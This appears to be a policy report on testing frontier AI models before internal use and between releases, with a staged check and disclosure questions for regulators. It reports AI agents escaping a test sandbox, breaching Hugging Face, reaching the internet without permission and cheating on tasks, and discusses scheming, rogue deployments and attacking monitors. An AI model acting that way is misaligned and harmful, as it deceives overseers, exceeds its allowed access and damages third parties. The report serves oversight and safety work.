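A thief can steal a model as soon as its weights exist. METR noted in January 2025 that this makes training harder to reverse than either internal use or a public launch. A company can end the risks of use by switching the model off, but someone can still steal the weights. Testing before internal use helps the company decide how well to guard them, though it doesn't prevent theft. If the company waits until launch to find out that a model is excellent at hacking, it may have protected the weights too lightly for months.

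Staff may also misuse the model. An employee with a helpful-only copy doesn't need a jailbreak, and the filters built for customers may not apply to internal tools. Stix and colleagues were more worried about the company as a whole. If AI research sped up sharply inside a company, they argued, a few people could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. This scenario is much more speculative than theft. Capability tests can't reveal what a company's leaders intend, but they can give its board or a government early notice of the capabilities those leaders control.

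The third danger is that agents act against their instructions while doing research or taking tests. METR warned that they might sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company or recruit human supporters, possibly during training. Stix and colleagues focused on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped train its successor could pass those goals on, and one that worked as a safety researcher could hide evidence of the scheming.

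In early 2025 these were mostly predictions. A year later METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment as periodic and not tied to releases. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that the agents these companies used internally could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing or having agreed to it, and that they might have a reason to try. This is a cautious finding about what could happen on a small scale, but it concerns models already in use inside the companies.

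### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how long internal use can last. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that the model was much better than its predecessors at tasks relevant to hacking and was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also reported that its staff had become, on average, about four times as productive with the model. Charnock and colleagues credit the company with publishing detailed test results, including the large increase in hacking ability, before it released the model.

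That disclosure was useful to people deciding how to prepare for a release, but it came too late to affect the weeks of internal use. To judge those weeks, an outsider would need to know when staff first got the model, which checkpoint they got, and what tests Anthropic had run on it by then. The scores published at the announcement aren't enough, because Anthropic was still developing the model while staff used it.

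Six weeks is also longer than outside testers usually get. A tester given four weeks, as METR was for GPT-5, would have started on a model like Mythos Preview at least two weeks after the company's staff did.

The invented company's version 3.0 would have the same problem. If staff began using it on February 1, six weeks before launch, they would have been using it for more than five weeks when the executives made their decision on March 10.

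### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a model with no launch date did serious harm outside the company that built it. OpenAI was running very hard hacking tests on several models when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had started training the research model, along with others, in May and June. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", then explained a week later that it was a prototype never intended for the public.

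The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also got into four accounts on other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data. The known harm was modest compared with what that access would have allowed.

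All this was an attempt to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the breach. OpenAI concluded that the agents turned to increasingly risky methods when they could neither solve a task nor give up.

The first signs had appeared two months earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this behavior in late May. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and the company resumed testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

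Testing at release could not have caught this behavior, because the model was never going to be released. METR's minimum, a test before widespread internal use, might also have missed it, since the behavior began in training. A check has to come before a model can act through tools at all.

But the breach happened during a dangerous capability evaluation, so running such tests earlier without other changes would also bring the danger forward. These tests are among the riskiest things a company does with a model before launch because testers switch off safeguards. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise its surroundings on these tasks more than a hundredfold. The company also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI found that the software's current version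 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its work. AISI is an independent tester with no product to sell, yet it made much the same mistake as OpenAI, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

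OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the work. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The first safety decision for such runs would then come months before a launch.

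### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU all have rules that cover internal use as well as release. Maheshwari and colleagues read all three as requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them. The table follows Kwon and Casper's description of the rules as they stood in January 2026, before New York amended its act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, before the amendment | EU AI Act and code of practice |
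| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Apparently, if a company puts a system into service for its own use; systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt |
| Regular reports | Quarterly summaries on internal use | Quarterly summaries on internal use | A Model Report when the model goes on the market; for internal systems, mainly the company's general safety framework |
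| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any time in the model's life |
| Unclear term | "Extensively" | "Extensively" | "Material" change |

Kwon and Casper found three gaps, the first of which is scope. Neither state's act defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Daily use by hundreds of engineers would surely count. Use of a research prototype by only a few testers might not, though the model that broke into Hugging Face was such a prototype. In the EU, a company might try to argue that a model it uses to improve other models falls under the exemption for models that serve only scientific research, although Kwon and Casper consider that exemption narrow.

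The second gap is timing. The rules suit a product that changes only at each release, but a company may continuously retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems. Neither state's act specified which changes require a new disclosure between reports. If a model entered internal use on February 1 and launched on March 15, the entire period of internal use before launch could fall between two quarterly summaries.

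Third, regulators know only what companies tell them. Internal use doesn't produce the complaints, news stories and independent tests that follow a public launch. The Californian summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test results, and neither California nor New York has an independent way to check what companies report. California protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's act, as Kwon and Casper read it, did not. New York required developers to register, so officials would know which companies to ask. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have let officials demand code and weights, but its penalties applied only once a company had released a system.

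Incident reports only partly make up for this. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach two days after its alarm, soon enough to meet either state's deadline if the deadline runs from when a company recognizes an incident. But one of its teams had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the breach, and a reporting deadline doesn't help if the people who see such signs don't recognize them as a problem.

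Measure 7.1 of the EU code is more specific. It requires a Model Report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, according to Charnock and colleagues. The AI Office would learn a good deal from this about a model like Mythos Preview, but only after the internal use had taken place.

Companies may also read their duties narrowly. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's process for severe risks covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Prioritizing that risk is sensible because it led to the Hugging Face breach. But for internal models, the process leaves out theft and misuse by staff, which OpenAI may handle under other policies.

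Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, but two official publications in autumn 2026 pointed to weaknesses in how the risks are managed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, argues that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks emerge "during AI development itself". AISI wants to develop better practices with companies and is not trying to make them compulsory. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release among ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements. The committee suggested that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies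 based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

### A check in three stages

None of these laws requires a specific test before internal use, so a developer has to design its own. A workable design is to run a short test, allow limited access while fuller tests run, and then widen access. The short test should take days, because researchers will find ways around a check that takes a month.

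The company first needs a secure place to run the tests. The test environment should have no route to the internet or to other internal systems, a monitor should review the agents' actions in real time, and someone on duty should have the authority to stop the run. All of this has to be ready by the time the model first uses tools in training.

The short test then has two parts, starting with the model's behavior. Testers leave its normal safeguards on and give it some tasks that are impossible and some with an obvious but forbidden shortcut, to see whether it stops and reports the problem. A model that tries to get around its limits shouldn't go on to a hacking test with its safeguards off. If it behaves well, testers run automated tests of hacking and AI research, the abilities that matter most for an agent inside a company. Expert work on biology can usually wait for the fuller tests,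 because it mainly concerns novices, who don't have access to the model yet.

The natural reference model is the one staff already use. If the new model stays within the margin in every domain, behaves no worse and gets no new permissions, staff can switch to it. Otherwise it goes through the stages below. The dates fit version 3.0's six-week schedule, and the group size is an example.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the model can do | What the next step requires |
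| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short test, January 28–29 | Testers | Act only inside the isolated environment | No attempt to get around limits; no score that calls for stronger security first |
| Limited access, February 1–24 | 50 named staff | Work on copies of code; no access to weights, passwords or training runs | Automated and expert tests, an attack on the monitoring system, and a written decision |
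| Wider access, from February 25 | Staff who need it | Use further tools and systems, added one at a time | A new short test for each new checkpoint or major permission |

Limiting the number of people who use the model keeps the monitoring manageable. Suppose each person starts 20 agent tasks a day and the monitor flags 1% of them. Fifty people would produce 10 flagged tasks a day, which one reviewer could read closely. With 5,000 people, there would be 1,000 flagged tasks a day, and reviewers would have to skim.

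Limiting what the model can do matters more than limiting how many people can use it. A single agent with a password that gives broad access can cause as much damage as a thousand agents without one, and the Hugging Face breach didn't depend on how many employees had access. The company should treat giving the model a new permission as seriously as letting a new group of people use it.

Attacking the monitoring system is worth the effort. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A three-week attack only just fits into the limited stage. Since one monitoring system usually covers many models, the company could also run the attack earlier, then retest only the parts of the system that a stronger model might defeat.

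On February 25, the wider group should get the checkpoint the experts tested rather than the newer one, because the testers need until March 3 to repeat the automated tests on the newer one.

The head of the research project shouldn't make the decision alone, because that person gains the most from early access. Stix and colleagues suggest a team to run internal deployment and a separate board to oversee it. They also propose that the company write a system card before internal use and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. For version 3.0, a few pages would be enough to list the checkpoint, the scores, the permissions and the name of whoever approved them.

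### Objections from developers

The check slows researchers down, and they will object to that. In July OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In August it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

But those delays mostly followed an accident, and the check disrupts work much less. In the example, the first 50 people wait two working days. Everyone else waits another 18 and can use the previous model in the meantime. The company loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one during the wait, which will usually be much smaller than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. When that advantage is very large, the company loses more by waiting, but the new model is also more likely to have abilities that nobody has tested.

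Competition is a harder problem. If Stix and colleagues are right that early use helps the leader pull ahead, a company that waits three weeks before using each model could fall behind one that doesn't. Companies will feel the most pressure to skip a voluntary check when the race is closest. That is a good reason to make the check a legal duty for all developers. It only weakly justifies skipping the check, because the people at Hugging Face had no say in how fast OpenAI worked.

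Internal use has no clear beginning, which makes it harder to decide when to test. A model passes gradually from its trainers to testers, then to a few engineers and finally to everyone, while its weights keep changing. But the company can trigger a check at events its own systems record, such as the first time the model gets a tool, the first time someone outside the training and testing teams can send it a task, and each time it gets a new password. Constant retraining is manageable if staff use a fixed checkpoint that the company replaces, say, every two weeks after another short test. The testers should compare each replacement with the last fully tested checkpoint.

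Companies also worry about secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use could reveal a company's research strategy or alarm competitors into moving faster. A description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. These concerns apply to publishing the results, and a company can run the whole check without publishing anything.

A company must still disclose something for outsiders to know that the check took place. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements. A company could announce that its most capable internal model had passed a short test on a certain date, without describing the model's design or its monitors. Maheshwari and colleagues would similarly share most evidence about threats from employees only with regulators.

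METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it a little protection, since thieves are less likely to look for something they haven't heard of. But it argues that the public bears part of the risk and should know what a company is doing about it. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may dislike a practice it reads about, even in a confidential report. They think a company is still better off hearing the objection before an accident, while it can change the practice.

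## Covering the time between releases

A company that tests each model before its staff use it, and again before launch, still has to decide what to do in the months between releases. During that time, it trains stronger models that the public hasn't seen, and outsiders find better ways to use the model they already have.

### How long the gaps are

The table lists the main releases by three developers since the start of 2025 and leaves out cheaper and more specialized models. A model's release date is when outsiders could first use it, even as a limited preview. Google's row ends in February 2026, so it leaves out Gemini 4, released later that year.

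| Developer | Main releases | Shortest gap | Median gap | Longest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2025: GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December). 2026: GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (June), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 4 weeks | 9 to 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Anthropic | 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November). 2026: Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Mythos 5 (June), Mythos 5.1 (September), Mythos 5.2 (November) | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
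| Google | 2025: Gemini 2.0 Pro (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November). 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 7 weeks | 13 weeks | 34 weeks |

Anthropic has released models at fairly regular intervals. Google went almost eight months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, although it updated the older model in the meantime. A company on that schedule that ran full assessments only at main launches would have gone almost eight months without one.

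Full assessments can also be further apart than releases. Anthropic skipped the comprehensive assessment for Opus 4.1, so the next model to have one launched at least four months after Opus 4.

### How much a gap can hide

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the best time horizon after g months will be 2^(g/3.6) times the old one.

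| Gap | Growth factor | A 10-hour time horizon becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 13 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 32 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | About 100 hours |

A company could launch a model that completes half of the ten-hour tasks it attempts, and six months later have one that completes half of the tasks that take four working days.

The growth factor measures the length of tasks, not their difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose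 fairly steadily each time the length doubled, so equal growth factors are more comparable for today's leading models, whose time horizons are many hours long.

The rate of growth is better established than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time is wrong by up to 10%, time horizons grow by a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every time horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

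A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks.

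His comparison is a good reason not to read "32 hours" as four days of any employee's work. It matters less for hacking, where an attacker often learns quickly whether an attempt worked, much as a model does in a benchmark. The growth factor is probably a worse guide to biology, where a model's user may wait days to learn that an experiment failed.

### Why one developer can depart from the trend

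The industry trend is based on public models from several companies, but an individual company's models improve in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 8. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half that in February, although its estimate was very uncertain.

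Abilities also grow at different rates. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the revised rate, task length would grow by a factor of 2.4 over a six-month gap between releases, rather than 1.7. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

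On an index of hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Both models appeared in April 2026, so a forecast that was roughly right for OpenAI would have been off by months for Anthropic. Epoch AI also had results for an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the April version. Even Anthropic could have underestimated the finished model if it had relied on that checkpoint.

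A company may also speed up its own research with models that nobody else has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before, measured by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

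If the time horizon of a developer's models doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, it would grow tenfold instead of threefold during a six-month gap between tests. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's index doesn't measure time horizons and the industry trend already includes Anthropic's public models.

Tests at launch can miss a dangerous change in the pace of AI progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. No test of a single model can detect such a doubling, because detecting it requires measurements over many months, and the company could cross the threshold in a week when it launches nothing. Anthropic stated in early November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had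 already met it.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. The results are one example of how much can change in a few months.

One network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defenses. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

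According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished this network in 6 of 10 attempts and which Anthropic also gave to its partners. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was better at this network. But it also completed AISI's second network, which includes industrial equipment and which the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a partner who knew only the first results could not have told from the name that the model had changed.

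AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run.

| Model | First released | Network | Complete successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The Last Ones | None |
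| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer checkpoint |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The time and cost of the median successful attack also fell, from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

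These results overstate what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These advantages matter less when comparing one OpenAI model with another, if all three models had them.

OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding between consecutive main releases in June and September. According to the formula for time horizons, they grow by a factor of only 1.8 in three months. Steady improvement can still produce a sudden jump when an attack needs many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and it can't retry. If it completes each step 90% of the time, only 3% of its attacks succeed. At 98% per step, 52% succeed, and at 99.5%, 85% do. A developer that counts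 only complete attacks may see almost no progress until the last few months, so it should also record how many steps the model completes, as AISI did with The Last Ones.

Rapid progress makes it hard to build tests that last. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and at the current rate time horizons would grow about 2.6 times in that period. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Anyone who starts building a test after one launch should design it for models two or three launches ahead.

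### How a released model becomes more dangerous

A model that customers already have can become more dangerous although its developer changes nothing.

One cause is better tools. Someone may connect the model to software that scans networks for weak points, so the model no longer has to write that software itself. Another is better prompts. Users may learn to divide an attack into small tasks, give each task to a separate copy of the model, and have another copy check the work. In the example with 32 steps, suppose new tools raise the chance of completing each step from 90% to 95%, and better prompts raise it to 98%. The share of attacks that succeed rises from 3% to 19% and then to 52%, with the same weights.

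Attackers can also buy more compute than a test allows. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its early networks. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The April result is therefore the minimum to expect from an attacker who can spend more or who waits until tokens are cheaper.

If a model's weights are public, other people can train it further, for example on records of successful attacks. The original developer never releases the new version, so a rule based on releases doesn't require anyone to test it. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can make similar changes, but the developer can inspect their training data and test the result.

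A developer can track these changes by retesting the released model, and a fine-tuned copy of it, with current tools and prompts. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't recall it after a bad result, but can use the result to warn people who might be attacked and to decide whether to publish the next model's weights.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic used to decide when to run a comprehensive assessment by effective compute and elapsed time. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it has launched a model. Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, defines what they cover. Each report describes the situation on a chosen coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication. It includes:

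- every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly by that date;
- any model in internal use that, according to Anthropic, could pose risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, if those risks significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. This always includes models that do large-scale research with full autonomy.

Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly launches a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish, whether or not it launches the model.

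This schedule lets the company revise its judgement when the evidence changes but the model doesn't, as Anthropic did in August when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior. Each report must also consider whether any decisions made since the last report to use higher-risk models internally still seem reasonable. Staff who approve such use therefore know they will have to defend the decision in a public, though redacted, report.

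The rules for internal models are narrow, however. If an unreleased model became much better at designing pathogens, that alone would not bring it into a Risk Report or require a separate analysis. The same is true of hacking, unless Anthropic decided that the ability also increased the risk from misalignment. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it, so a company that is slow to investigate a strong internal model would get more time.

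Even when Risk Reports are published on schedule, some models can go uncovered for months. Suppose Anthropic chooses a coverage date 30 days before publication and launches a modest update the next day. If the next report comes six months after the first, the update will have been out for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. The update's system card should fill part of that gap. Anthropic must also include evaluation results for every covered model, but the policy doesn't specify that they have to be new. A report could use a model's scores from launch, even if the model would now score higher with better tools.

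### METR's assessment of four companies

METR organized its 2026 pilot around companies instead of individual products. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, wrote a private report for each company, and then published a joint one.

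It organized the evidence around whether agents had the means to act harmfully, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the company's attempts to find and stop them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, so the reassuring part of the conclusion was likely to go out of date soon.

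The pilot covered only this kind of danger and did not assess, for example, whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. It also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and each could redact or anonymize what it had supplied. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither well supported nor important to its main assessment, but the companies did not have the right to approve the final report.

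| | Anthropic's Risk Reports | METR's pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Anthropic | METR |
| Timing | Every three to six months, plus separate analyses | One month in early 2026, designed to repeat |
| Public models | All of them | As supporting evidence |
| Internal models | Those that significantly increase two kinds of risk | Each company's most capable |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Agents running without human knowledge or permission |
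| What could end it | Anthropic changes its policy | Companies decline to take part |

Risk Reports cover more dangers than METR's exercise and have a firmer schedule, but Anthropic decides which internal models belong in them. METR examined the strongest internal models and could compare evidence from several companies, but it couldn't require them to take part again. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise that ran from August to October 2026. More than four months passed between the two exercises, long enough for time horizons to more than double at the current rate.

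Regular company reports and outside assessments would work well together. A company could publish its own report every three months and let an outside group examine its strongest internal model halfway between reports. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report, but reviewing a company's report can't replace examining the model itself.

### Making one assessment last longer

A developer can also try to make each assessment cover the models that will follow. METR did some of this when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, describing its aim as assessing whether "a new model, or near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. It did the same with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, considering further development as well as the model OpenAI released.

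To do this, testers first estimate the new model's ability, then project how much later models could improve. If the projected ability stays below the level at which serious harm becomes plausible, the conclusion can apply to later models until the two meet. With time horizons, the number of months is

> g = d × log₂(T/h)

where h is the model's time horizon, T is the time horizon at which the developer would become concerned, and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose h is 10 hours, T is 40 hours and d is 3.6 months. The time horizon can double twice before it reaches T, so the assessment lasts 7.2 months.

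That figure is optimistic. If the human times contain the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true time horizon could be 23 hours instead of 10, and the assessment would last only 2.9 months. If the company's models also improve twice as fast as the industry's, it would last only about six weeks. The company then has to subtract any lead that its internal models have over the tested model. If staff are using a model two months ahead, the assessment may expire before it is published.

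Sudden jumps in ability are harder to allow for. A model as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview was on hacking would use up seven of the 7.2 months at once. A forward-looking assessment therefore needs conditions under which it expires early, such as a score above the projection or a training run much larger than the testers expected. It also works only for abilities with a reasonably steady trend. A developer should not use a time horizon measured on software tasks to clear future models for biology.

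METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The margin also shrinks because each new model starts closer to T. Once h reaches half of T, the assessment stays valid for only one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the current rate, even if the testers measured everything correctly.

### A timetable between two launches

The hypothetical company launches version 3.0 on March 15, 2027 and version 3.1 on June 14. Another full assessment wouldn't make sense in the thirteen weeks between them, and Anthropic's early experience with testing every three months suggests it would be rushed. But the company could run the two-day quick check on April 12 and May 10.

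On each date, the testers would run the test on version 3.0, with the best tools and prompts that outsiders have found since launch, and on the strongest model in internal use, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. They would compare both sets of results with version 3.0's results from March, using the margins the company set then. Testing on both dates would take four working days in total.

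With no launch to delay, a company can easily fail to act on a bad result, so it should decide in advance how it will respond to each one. If version 3.0's hacking score has risen beyond the margin, experts re-examine the model and engineers tighten its filters, or the company withdraws the new tool until they have. If the internal model has exceeded the margin, the company removes its most powerful permissions, and the security team protects its weights better before training continues. One named executive should have the authority to order these steps on the day the scores arrive.

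## Checking from outside whether the testing was adequate

A regulator, journalist or customer usually sees only the system card, perhaps a summary by an outside tester, and any periodic reports the company publishes. These can run to hundreds of pages, and the facts needed to judge whether the testing was adequate may take up only a few lines, so it helps to look for them in a fixed order.

### Eight questions

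1. Which checkpoint did the testers use for each result? METR (2026), for example, stated that OpenAI gave it both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.
2. On what dates did they test it? The dates show how long the testers had and how much training came afterwards.
3. When did the company's staff begin using the model, and which tests had the company run by then?
4. Which tests did the developer run on this model, and which results or conclusions did it carry over from an earlier one?
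5. What was the reference model in each domain, and how well had the developer tested that one?
6. How much elicitation did the testers do? A useful answer gives hours of work, attempts per task, tools and computing limits.
7. Who outside the company examined the model, what could they use, and could the company change what they wrote?
8. What has changed since the tests, in the model, its tools, its safeguards or what attackers know?

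The first question is which checkpoint the testers had, because the other answers depend on it. Four weeks of outside testing is weak evidence about the released model if the testers had a much earlier version.

Even a clear score may depend on choices that only the tester can explain. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Readers who saw only the estimate would not know this.

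### The questions applied to Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, 60 days after Opus 5. The table applies the questions to three short documents that a reader might start with: the executive summary of the system card, the launch page, and METR's summary of its own test. A regulator should search the full system card before counting an unanswered question against the company.

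| Question | What a reader can learn from the summaries | What to look for in the full card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | Anthropic used a helpful-only variant in its influence campaign test | The checkpoint behind each biology, hacking and AI research score |
| Dates | METR had access for 10 business days | When Anthropic's tests began and ended, and when training stopped |
| Internal use | Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own development | The day staff got the model, and the tests before that day |
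| New or carried over | New tests in biology, AI research and hacking; the conclusion on misalignment comes from the August Risk Report | Why the August argument applies to a later model |
| Reference model | Mythos 5.1 for dangerous capabilities, with Opus 5 as well for hacking; mainly Opus 5 for refusals | The size of each difference and its uncertainty |
| Elicitation | Little beyond the helpful-only variant | Hours, attempts, tools and computing limits |
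| Outside testers | Frontier Design and METR | What each one tested, and whether a government body took part |
| Changes since | Anthropic made its jailbreak safeguards stricter for the time being | What the safeguards will be afterwards |

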